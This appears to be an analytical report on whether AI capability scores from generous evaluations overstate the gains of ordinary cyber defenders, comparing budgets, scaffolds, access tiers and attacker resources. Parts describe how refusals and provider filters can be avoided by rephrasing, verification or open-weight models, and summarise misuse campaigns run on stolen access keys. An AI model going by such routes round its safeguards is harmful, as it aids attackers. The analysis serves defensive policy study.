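| Gain from resubmission with feedback | +7.5 | +25.2 | +15.7 |
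| Gain from resubmission without feedback | +5.3 | +9.3 | +12.7 |
| Score with all tokens in one run | 62.5% | 41.7% | 50.1% |
| Score with the same tokens split over ten runs | 65.3% | 60.6% | 78.4% |

The budget increases differed greatly in size, so the gains are compared per doubling of the budget. Scores rose by about 3.5 points per doubling on FrontierMath, 1.9 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.03 on HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems.

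Problems with a checkable answer gain more from a larger budget because the agent can tell when to keep working. On FrontierMath it can write a program, try small cases and discard a formula that gives the wrong numbers. This probably explains why feedback from the test added only half a point to the gain from a larger budget. On Humanity's Last Exam the answers are also right or wrong, but the model has no tools for testing its guesses, and feedback nearly doubled the gain, from 8.3 points to 15.5. A scientist with an unsolved question has no such feedback, so the smaller gain is closer to her situation.

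HealthBench's curve may be flat because a medical conversation has no single correct answer to show the model that it should continue. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the flat curve could also come from gaps in the models' knowledge, a grader that can't distinguish the best answers, or an unsuitable scaffold.

HealthBench shows large gains from resubmission and parallel runs but only a tiny gain from a bigger budget, partly because they are measured differently. For the large gains, an answer counts as a success if it scores above 0.38, the median. The models also made 90% of the resubmission gain within three submissions, so little of it depended on a long run. The 78.4% is a pass@10 score, which a doctor could match only by recognising the best of ten answers herself.

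Splitting the tokens across ten short runs helped far less on FrontierMath, where GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. Ten runs began to outperform one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam and more than 9 million on FrontierMath. A mathematician with 2 million tokens would therefore do better to use them all in one run.

### Missing comparisons

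Developers' reports on chemical and biological tests rarely give full details of the testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None of the three fully described how the testers had elicited the model's performance.

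The answer format can change the conclusion drawn from a test. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test where the model picks one correct option. Reed and colleagues point out that when the test's creators required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Old questions can also hide differences. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative. If a model solves nearly everything under any conditions, the gap between elicited and routine scores will look close to zero.

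None of these biology and chemistry studies ran one model on the same tasks under both an evaluator's full conditions and a scientist's ordinary ones. SpatialBench comes closest, but it varied only the scaffold. On SpatialBench, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 26% of one-step runs and 50% of runs with six or more steps, but the model chose when to stop, so these figures don't show whether a larger budget would raise its score. All 119 runs that reached the 100-step limit came from Grok models, and all failed.

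Biology has no equivalent of the sevenfold change in time horizon that AISI measured on cyber tasks, or of the delay in months calculated from it. The gains from making many attempts at capture-the-flag tasks carry over to science tasks only where a program can score the result, as in ResearchGym. A security scaffold's advantage also shouldn't be added to a biology score. Latch had a similar lead over Claude Code, but CORE-Agent trailed Claude Code by 36 points with the same model. A vaccine laboratory could measure its own gap by running a tuned scaffold and an off-the-shelf agent on old, unpublished projects whose experimental results it already knows.

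## What defenders run in practice

A hospital or laboratory that wants to measure its own gap must first record its routine conditions, which vary widely between organizations. An analyst working alone may use a coding agent with its default settings. A security team may have a company plan, a monthly spending limit and somebody who can write instructions for the agent. A government agency or large software company may build its own scaffold, run it for days and employ specialists to check the results. The same model would have a different routine score in each case, and the agency's score could match or exceed the evaluator's.

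### An analyst who keeps the defaults

An analyst who doesn't change the effort setting gets the level the product's developer chose. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) recorded these defaults on 10 October 2026 while planning an experiment. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort, and Codex ran GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort. Each company defines its own effort labels, so "low" in one product may mean as much reasoning as "medium" in another. Either company can also change its default in the next release.

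Tests of off-the-shelf agents do not always keep these defaults. CWE-bench, for example, used high effort, so its scores may be better than an analyst would get with the default settings. One small comparison suggests that effort matters little for log investigation. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the Splunk questions at its standard setting and at high effort. The score rose from 81.0% to 81.4%, and the cost rose by 14%. Effort may matter more in a long search for an unknown flaw.

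Logs from one organisation record much lighter use of AI than any agent test involves. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, summarises a study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. Understanding commands accounted for 31% of the use and writing or editing text for 22%. About 41% of the interactions were one-off, and only some analysts kept using the model. GPT-4 is several generations old, so analysts may use today's tools more heavily.

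For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Eight of them used language models daily, 11 several times a week, and six weekly or monthly. Four of the six managers and security chiefs used one daily, but none of the seven analysts did. Most of the 25 valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports but rejected them for core decisions such as analysing an incident. They attributed this more to their own centres' lack of readiness and people's tendency to rely too much on the output than to the models themselves. The study included only people with experience of language models, so use among all security staff is probably lower.

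### A team with a paid plan and a spending cap

A company plan can include a scaffold specialised for security work, which the customer doesn't have to build or adjust. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a product that scans a code repository, traces how data moves through it and explains each suspected flaw, giving its severity, the model's confidence and a way to reproduce the problem. The product also writes repair instructions, which the user can open in Claude Code. Such a product is hard to classify as either tuned or off-the-shelf.

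Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Project Glasswing participants. At the full input price, a spending cap of $1,000 a month pays for 40 million tokens, fewer than the 50 million that AISI's cyber tests allow for a single attempt. Discounts on text that the model rereads can make the real cost much lower.

Some teams with modest budgets still build their own tools. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of hackathons in which nine government organisations used leading models to search public government code for weaknesses. They spent £13,000 on tokens, about £1,400 per organisation, and reported 407 findings, at about £32 per finding. The most serious would have let an attacker bypass a login or run programs on a government system. The departments fixed all the critical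 findings. Other findings were weaknesses that staff already knew about and had guarded against.

One team sent each repository through six agents that checked one another's work, and then a person read every line. Another ran conventional scanners first and gave the model the results as leads. A third packaged its audit methods as five "skills", instruction files that an agent can load when needed. The Centre concluded that the structure around the model mattered most, ahead of the choice of model. However, it did not report running a plain coding agent on the same code, so this conclusion rests on the judgement of experienced users rather than a measurement of the structure's effect.

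Skills help only if the agent loads them. Lee and colleagues cite a test of 600 skills in which 64 had descriptions that did not prompt the agent to load them. They also calculate that if an agent needs four skills and has an independent 60% chance of loading each, it will load all four only 13% of the time. A team that has written good instructions may therefore get an untuned result without noticing.

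### A small model in a working security team

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 14-month study of a large university's security operations centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an agent to help triage alerts. The agent is a basic ReAct loop that reads a ticket, searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model small enough to run on one machine in the centre. Sensitive data stayed on the university's network, and the centre paid nothing per token.

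Six analysts used the agent on 108 tickets over about three months. They reused all or part of its text in 98 final reports, kept its recommendation in 74 cases and agreed with its verdict in 72. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30 to 50% of their time per ticket.

GLM-4.7-Flash scored 38.4% on the Splunk questions, the lowest of any model that Kassianik and colleagues tried. A weak model can still be useful for triage, because most alerts are harmless and much of the work is copying details from one system into another. The Splunk score would have been a poor predictor of the model's usefulness for triage.

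The biggest increase in use came after the researchers made the agent attach a screenshot of each source it had consulted. In the first four weeks, before this change, analysts gave the agent only three tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. In the two months after the change, analysts used it on 105 tickets. The agent's investigations were much the same as before, but people could now check them at a glance, an improvement that capability scores do not measure.

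Many disagreements arose because the agent lacked information that the analysts had. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Of those 26, 15 concerned a tunnelling service that students often set up on their own devices. The agent could not have learned this from any of its tools, even with a larger token budget.

The study does not show how accurate the agent was. Analysts chose which tickets to give it and saw its answer before deciding, and the estimate of time saved relies on their own reports of how long manual work takes. Banstola and colleagues considered a controlled experiment unfeasible in a working centre. The research survey lists a 37% cut in investigation time with an earlier assistant, HuntGPT, but notes that HuntGPT's evaluation was small. Together, this is thin evidence for how defenders use AI, because the two field studies each cover one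 organisation, the interview study covers 25 people, and none of the three randomly assigned analysts or tickets to conditions with and without AI.

### Refusals and access tiers

A better scaffold or a larger budget does not help if the model refuses the task or the provider's filter blocks it. AISI switched off the providers' filters for its cyber tests and acknowledges that the public does not get the models in this form.

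Kassianik and colleagues found that access can have a large effect on scores. They ran three versions of GPT-5.6 on Cybench and the Splunk questions before and after OpenAI verified their account, around 20 July 2026.

| Model | Cybench runs refused before | Cybench before | Cybench after | Splunk before | Splunk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
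| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Before verification, Sol solved all 11 of the Cybench runs it did not refuse, and Terra solved 77 of its 78. Fewer refusals are therefore by far the most likely explanation for Sol's rise from 9.4% to 87.2%.

Kassianik and colleagues nevertheless do not attribute the changes to verification. They did not run verified and unverified accounts side by side, so the date of the runs and the behaviour of OpenAI's servers may have changed along with the account's status, which the test logs do not record. The defensive scores support this caution. None of the three models refused a Splunk question before verification, so a change in refusals cannot explain why all three scores fell by 12 to 14 points. Luna's Cybench score also fell. Something besides refusals probably changed,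 but the data cannot show whether it was connected to the new access tier.

The test may also exaggerate how much an unverified analyst would lose, because it stopped each run at the first refusal, while a person could rephrase the request or explain that she owns the server. But Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs before using a single tool. In the Splunk test, refusals affected only five of its 93 runs. Refusals are therefore a much bigger problem for a defender who attacks her own network to test it than for one who reads logs. A defender whose requests are refused could also switch to an open-weight model, since neither DeepSeek model refused anything in either test.

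Companies have begun to offer defenders special access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts certain safeguards for security professionals with a legitimate purpose. Anthropic also offers a stronger model, Mythos 5, in a restricted form. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that defenders can use the model's abilities without the model itself becoming available to people who might misuse it. Mythos 5 runs inside Claude Security, which SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes as a public beta for Claude Enterprise customers. The news site TNW (2026) adds that these customers cannot use Mythos 5 for anything else, and that a person has to approve every patch. A hospital with this plan could have Mythos 5 search its code but not investigate an intrusion.

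### Programmes with their own scaffolds and reviewers

A well-funded defensive programme can give a model conditions as generous as those of an evaluation. Google developed Naptime, its 2024 evaluation scaffold, into Big Sleep, an agent that searches real software for unknown flaws. The US military research agency DARPA held a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, to encourage others to build such systems. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching open-source software for flaws and repairing them without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits.

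DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for models, which was less than a quarter of the teams' model credits. DARPA's figure of about $152 per success counts every accepted crash, repair, assessment or combined report as a success. Dividing total spending by the 43 repaired flaws gives about $8,300 each, although the money also paid for the other results. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems.

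Large budgets and elaborate scaffolds did not guarantee good results. Zhang and colleagues found that the winning team gained most of its lead after close competitors' systems had stopped working. They also tested Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, giving it, for each flaw, an input that triggered it. Over three runs, it correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws for about $120 in total. A simple agent specialised for security repaired 31 for about $222. Both had an easier job than the competing systems, which had to find the flaws themselves. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

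Project Glasswing had a far larger budget. Anthropic committed $100 million in model credits, enough for 80,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each at Mythos Preview's full input price. Cloudflare reported that it had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems by May 2026, and its staff considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

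Repairs to other people's open-source software have been much slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November, which listed 37,966 findings. Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and more than 1,600 as duplicates. VulnCheck itself counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, so the ledger may miss some fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details.

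Companies can fix their own code faster than open-source flaws get fixed. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference in speed largely to companies owning the code they fix, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. A defender who controls the code may therefore fix more flaws than a programme with a stronger model but no such control.

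AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week defensive exercise that used very few tokens. Staff tried three ways of finding configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's research platform. They pointed a commercial coding agent at the source code, ran an autonomous agent built with AISI's evaluation software, and had a security researcher steer a commercial coding agent and approve each action.

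The source-code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it took the most human time because experienced engineers had to check the reports. Many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. The autonomous agent and the steered agent both found a flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data through a five-step attack. One model found this attack using under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. The steered agent was a product any company can buy, so expert guidance was enough to find the flaw without a custom scaffold.

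## Does an elicited score overstate what defenders gain?

The AISI staff who found a serious flaw for under £150 had skills that most hospitals lack, so their success does not show what an ordinary defender gains from a high-scoring model. The case for thinking that the score overstates her gain runs as follows:

1. Testers obtained the published score under generous conditions.
2. Most defenders work under tighter conditions.
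3. The same model scores materially lower under the tighter conditions.
4. The attackers who matter lose less of the score than defenders do.
5. Therefore, anyone who reads the score as an equal gain for both sides overstates defence.

Without premise 4, the argument shows only that most defenders will get less from the model than its score suggests. The shortfall might be just as large for attackers.

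### Published scores and ordinary defenders

Some published scores come from modest budgets. Kassianik and colleagues capped most attempts at $2.10, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave off-the-shelf agents one hour. These scores understate what either side could do with more money, so premise 1 is false for them. But it can still be wrong to read them as equally accurate for both sides. A score at $2 per task may be about right for the hospital analyst and far too low for an intelligence service that would spend $200. The argument depends on a difference in resources between attackers and defenders, whichever of them the test resembles.

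Some defenders are better equipped than most evaluators. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a scaffold that the browser's developers built on their existing testing systems. It ran many agents in parallel, each searching one file, and Firefox engineers helped improve it as the reports came in. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Not all of them came from AI, since 41 were outside reports and some came from older methods. Smaller organisations can get part of this advantage, because Anthropic offers qualifying customers' security teams the scaffold that it and its partners used with Mythos Preview.

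Most organisations, however, are less well equipped than Mozilla. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install updates slowly. It cites a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Premise 2 therefore holds for most organisations. But a well-equipped software company also protects its customers. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits, even if its own token budget is small.

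The best objection to premise 3 is that off-the-shelf agents now match many evaluation scaffolds, so defenders lose less performance by using them than they did in 2024. Smaller token budgets and fewer attempts still lower scores, mainly when the agent has to find an unknown flaw and much less when it repairs a reported one. Premise 3 is therefore true of some defensive jobs and nearly false of others, so no single discount to the elicited score works for all of them.

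### The resources attackers have

Many attackers also use ordinary tools. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the people behind them, 80% had misused Claude Code, which an analyst might also install. Risk scores were similar whether they used a chat window, a coding agent or a direct connection to the model. If attackers and defenders work with the same agent and similar budgets, premise 4 fails. An equal cut in budget might even hurt attackers more. Kassianik and colleagues compared four models on capture-the-flag tasks and log questions, and for two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, the cut lowered capture-the-flag scores more.

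The attackers who matter most may not be typical, though. The highest-risk actor in the data ran an espionage campaign that used about as many attack techniques as dozens of medium-risk actors did. According to Guru and colleagues, this actor differed from the others in having a scaffold that let Claude Code carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. The sample also leaves out attackers Anthropic did not catch, including any who run open-weight models on their own machines.

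Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person who attacked European political parties, media organisations and their software suppliers, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The attacker used a publicly available agent framework and had Claude help write additional tools. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so other customers paid for the tokens. Defenders could use the same public part of the scaffold, but most hospitals, for example, would have to pay for their own tokens. Anthropic says the cases in its report are among the most notable it has found and are not typical.

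An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by trying many targets. If a criminal's agent has an independent 5% chance of breaking into each of 40 hospitals, it has an 87% chance of getting into at least one. A criminal who does not care which victim pays can therefore succeed even if the agent only achieves its routine score. Each hospital still faces only a 5% risk from that criminal, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheaper and therefore more frequent. Twenty such criminals targeting the same hospital would raise its risk to 64%.

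The evidence for premise 4 is therefore strongest for state groups with their own scaffolds and for criminals with stolen computing power, but weak for the larger number of attackers who use Claude Code much as a defender would.

### What defenders know and what they must cover

Scores from attack tests may understate what defenders can do, because these tests often withhold advantages that defenders already have. A hospital's staff know which machines are on the network, have the passwords and can test openly and legally. A software company also has the source code. Mozilla let its agents alter part of the browser so that they could start from the position of an attacker who had already broken through one layer of protection. It also plans to scan each code change as developers add it, which could catch flaws before any attacker has a copy of the software.

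Defenders may also get a stronger model first. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview before Anthropic considered it safe to release models of that strength generally. In the cyber attacks that Anthropic's threat report describes, the attackers used weaker Claude models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber use of Mythos. (It cannot see what attackers do with other companies' models.)

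Despite these advantages, a defender has to close every flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose a system has ten serious flaws and the defender has an independent 90% chance of finding and fixing each. She fixes all ten only 35% of the time, so an attacker who can find whatever is left gets in 65% of the time.

Layers of protection lower the attacker's chances. Mozilla says that a single critical or high-severity bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker generally has to combine several. If a system has three layers with ten flaws each, and the attacker needs an open flaw in every layer, the same 90% repair rate leaves a complete route in only 28% of cases. A defender can also sometimes block a whole class of attacks at once. Mozilla had earlier frozen certain internal objects by default, and its logs show that many of the AI agents' attempts failed for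 this reason.

Murphy and Stone summarise a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe that helps to explain why organisations may fare differently. When both sides invest little, more investment helps the attacker, because the defender has probably not found the flaw that the attacker finds. It helps the defender once both invest a lot, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and the defender can eventually find them all. Real systems keep changing, so the defender may never finish. Still, by this reasoning the same AI model could help Mozilla more than its attackers, and help a hospital's attackers more than the hospital.

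A defender can also cover more flaws by combining models. On CWE-bench, the best single agent completed 198 of the 250 tasks at least once in four attempts, while the three leading agents together completed 226. To get the full benefit, the defender would have to recognise which repairs are correct. An attacker could combine models in the same way.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gives some evidence that attack is not always easier. Live contests in which agents attacked and defended at the same time showed no statistically significant difference between success at breaking in and success at defending while keeping services running. This does not prove that the two are equally easy. The contests also put both sides under the same constraints, so they cannot test premise 4, that the constraints differ.

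### Why a delay still matters

Falling prices are a good reason to doubt that the gap is permanent. On CWE-bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within ten points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about a fiftieth of the price. If defenders with ordinary budgets can soon afford the performance that now requires a generous budget, they will get it late rather than never, with a delay of very roughly 8 to 13 months based on the AISI trends.

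How much the wait matters depends on how long attackers wait. Suppose the frontier time horizon doubles every *T* months, attackers use what was possible *L*_A months ago, and defenders use what was possible *L*_D months ago. The attackers' horizon is then

2^((*L*_D − *L*_A)/*T*)

times the defenders'. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, attackers who are one month behind and defenders who are ten months behind, the ratio is about 3.8. It stays at 3.8 for as long as both delays last, even though the defenders' own tools keep improving. Cheaper tokens reduce the ratio only if price is what holds defenders back.

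Other things often hold defenders back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI tools lack standard quality assurance methods, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors that need reliability. Attackers don't have this constraint. A hospital that tests a new agent for nine months before giving it access to patient systems may be acting responsibly, but an attacker can try the same model the day it is released.

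Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone installs the fix. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports on the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covers 13,000 organisations. Those organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. These data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI did not cause the slowdown, but a large number of new findings could make it worse.

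Software makers also face delays. By May 2026, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Even Mozilla's record month required code from more than 100 people.

For some flaws, even a faster patch would come too late. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, so attackers start, on average, a week before a patch exists. Defenders can avoid such an attack only if they or the software's maker find the flaw first, or if another layer of protection stops it.

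The delay can favour defenders when they get the better model first and can act on its findings. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, writes that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Mozilla could do both, but a hospital can't do either for old equipment that nobody updates any more.

### Two attackers and two defenders

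The same published scores can mislead in either direction, as an invented example shows. An evaluator reports that a model succeeds at 60% of attack tasks and 60% of defence tasks, each with 50 million tokens. An intelligence service and a software company can afford that budget, but a criminal gang and a hospital can afford only 2 million tokens.

| Invented success rate | 2 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
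|---|---|---|
| Attack | 25% | 60% |
| Defence, steep curve | 20% | 60% |
| Defence, flat curve | 55% | 60% |

The defensive curve is steep if defenders have to find the flaw themselves, and flat if someone has already reported it to them. In a simple model, each system has one serious flaw. The defender works on it first, and the attacker can break in only if the flaw is still there. If the defender succeeds with probability *D* and the attacker with an independent probability *A*, the chance of a break-in is (1 − *D*) × *A*. Someone who applied the published scores to everyone would estimate that chance at 40% × 60%, or 24%.

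| Defender and attacker | Break-in, steep curve | Break-in, flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, intelligence service | 24% | 24% |
| Software company, criminal gang | 10% | 10% |
| Hospital, intelligence service | 48% | 27% |
| Hospital, criminal gang | 20% | 11% |

The argument's conclusion holds if the hospital has to find the flaw itself and the attacker is the intelligence service. The true risk is then 48%, twice the 24% implied by the published scores. If someone has reported the flaw and the attacker is the gang, the true risk is 11%, so the published scores understate the hospital's protection. In the other two hospital cases, the errors nearly cancel.

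The example assumes that the hospital always fixes a reported flaw before the intelligence service reaches it. If the intelligence service gets there first half the time, the hospital's risk rises from 27% to about 44%. Slow patching then adds nearly as much risk as having to search for the flaw with a small budget.

### From a task score to defensive uplift

Defensive uplift is how much better defenders do with an AI system than without it, and even a perfectly accurate routine score doesn't measure that. If a model repairs 60% of flaws, but the hospital's staff would have repaired the same ones in the same time, the uplift is zero. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group that works without the system.

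In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared penetration testers working with and without AI. They matched 40 testers in pairs by experience and randomly gave one of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical network. The testers with AI made more valid findings, on more machines, and more of them found weaknesses in the internal network. The same agent working alone did not gain a foothold on any internal machine. Testing only the agent would therefore have given little sign of how much it could help a person reach the internal network.

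However, the highest individual score went to a tester working without AI. Testers with AI also strayed outside the permitted targets much more often, which could cause legal trouble or damage systems in a real test. A count of valid findings doesn't measure that risk.

In biology, a model working alone can score higher than a person using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave some novices access to several models and limited others to the internet, for up to 13 hours. The novices with models gained a lot, doing better than the internet-only group on nearly all tasks, but the models often did even better alone. Learning when to accept the model's answer might help such a user more than extra tokens would.

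Evidence about other defensive work is thinner. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that security analysts with an AI investigation product completed simulated cases 45 to 61% faster and 22 to 29% more accurately than analysts without it. The product's vendor took part in the study, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which each participant repairs some software flaws with AI and others without it, so differences in skill between people matter less. Hidden security tests catch patches that only appear to work. The pilot had only eight students, who used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. Their repairs passed all the security tests 50% of the time with AI and 44% without, a difference of one repair out of 16. Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 developers for the full trial.

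None of these four studies compared users who had an evaluator's budget with users who had an ordinary one, so they cannot show whether uplift falls as steeply as task scores when resources shrink. A trial could test this by adding a third group with a larger token budget and a tuned scaffold.

Positive uplift does not guarantee that defenders end up safer, because attackers gain too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues for asking whether and how AI shifts the balance, because asking which side it favours overall helps little in choosing a policy. In the invented example with a reported flaw, suppose that without AI the hospital would repair the flaw 25% of the time, and that attacks on an unrepaired flaw would succeed 5% of the time for the gang and 40% for the intelligence service. AI raises the hospital's repair rate by 30 points, to 55%. Its risk from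 the intelligence service falls slightly, from 30% to 27%, but its risk from the gang nearly triples, from about 4% to 11%, because the gang's attacks rarely succeeded without AI.
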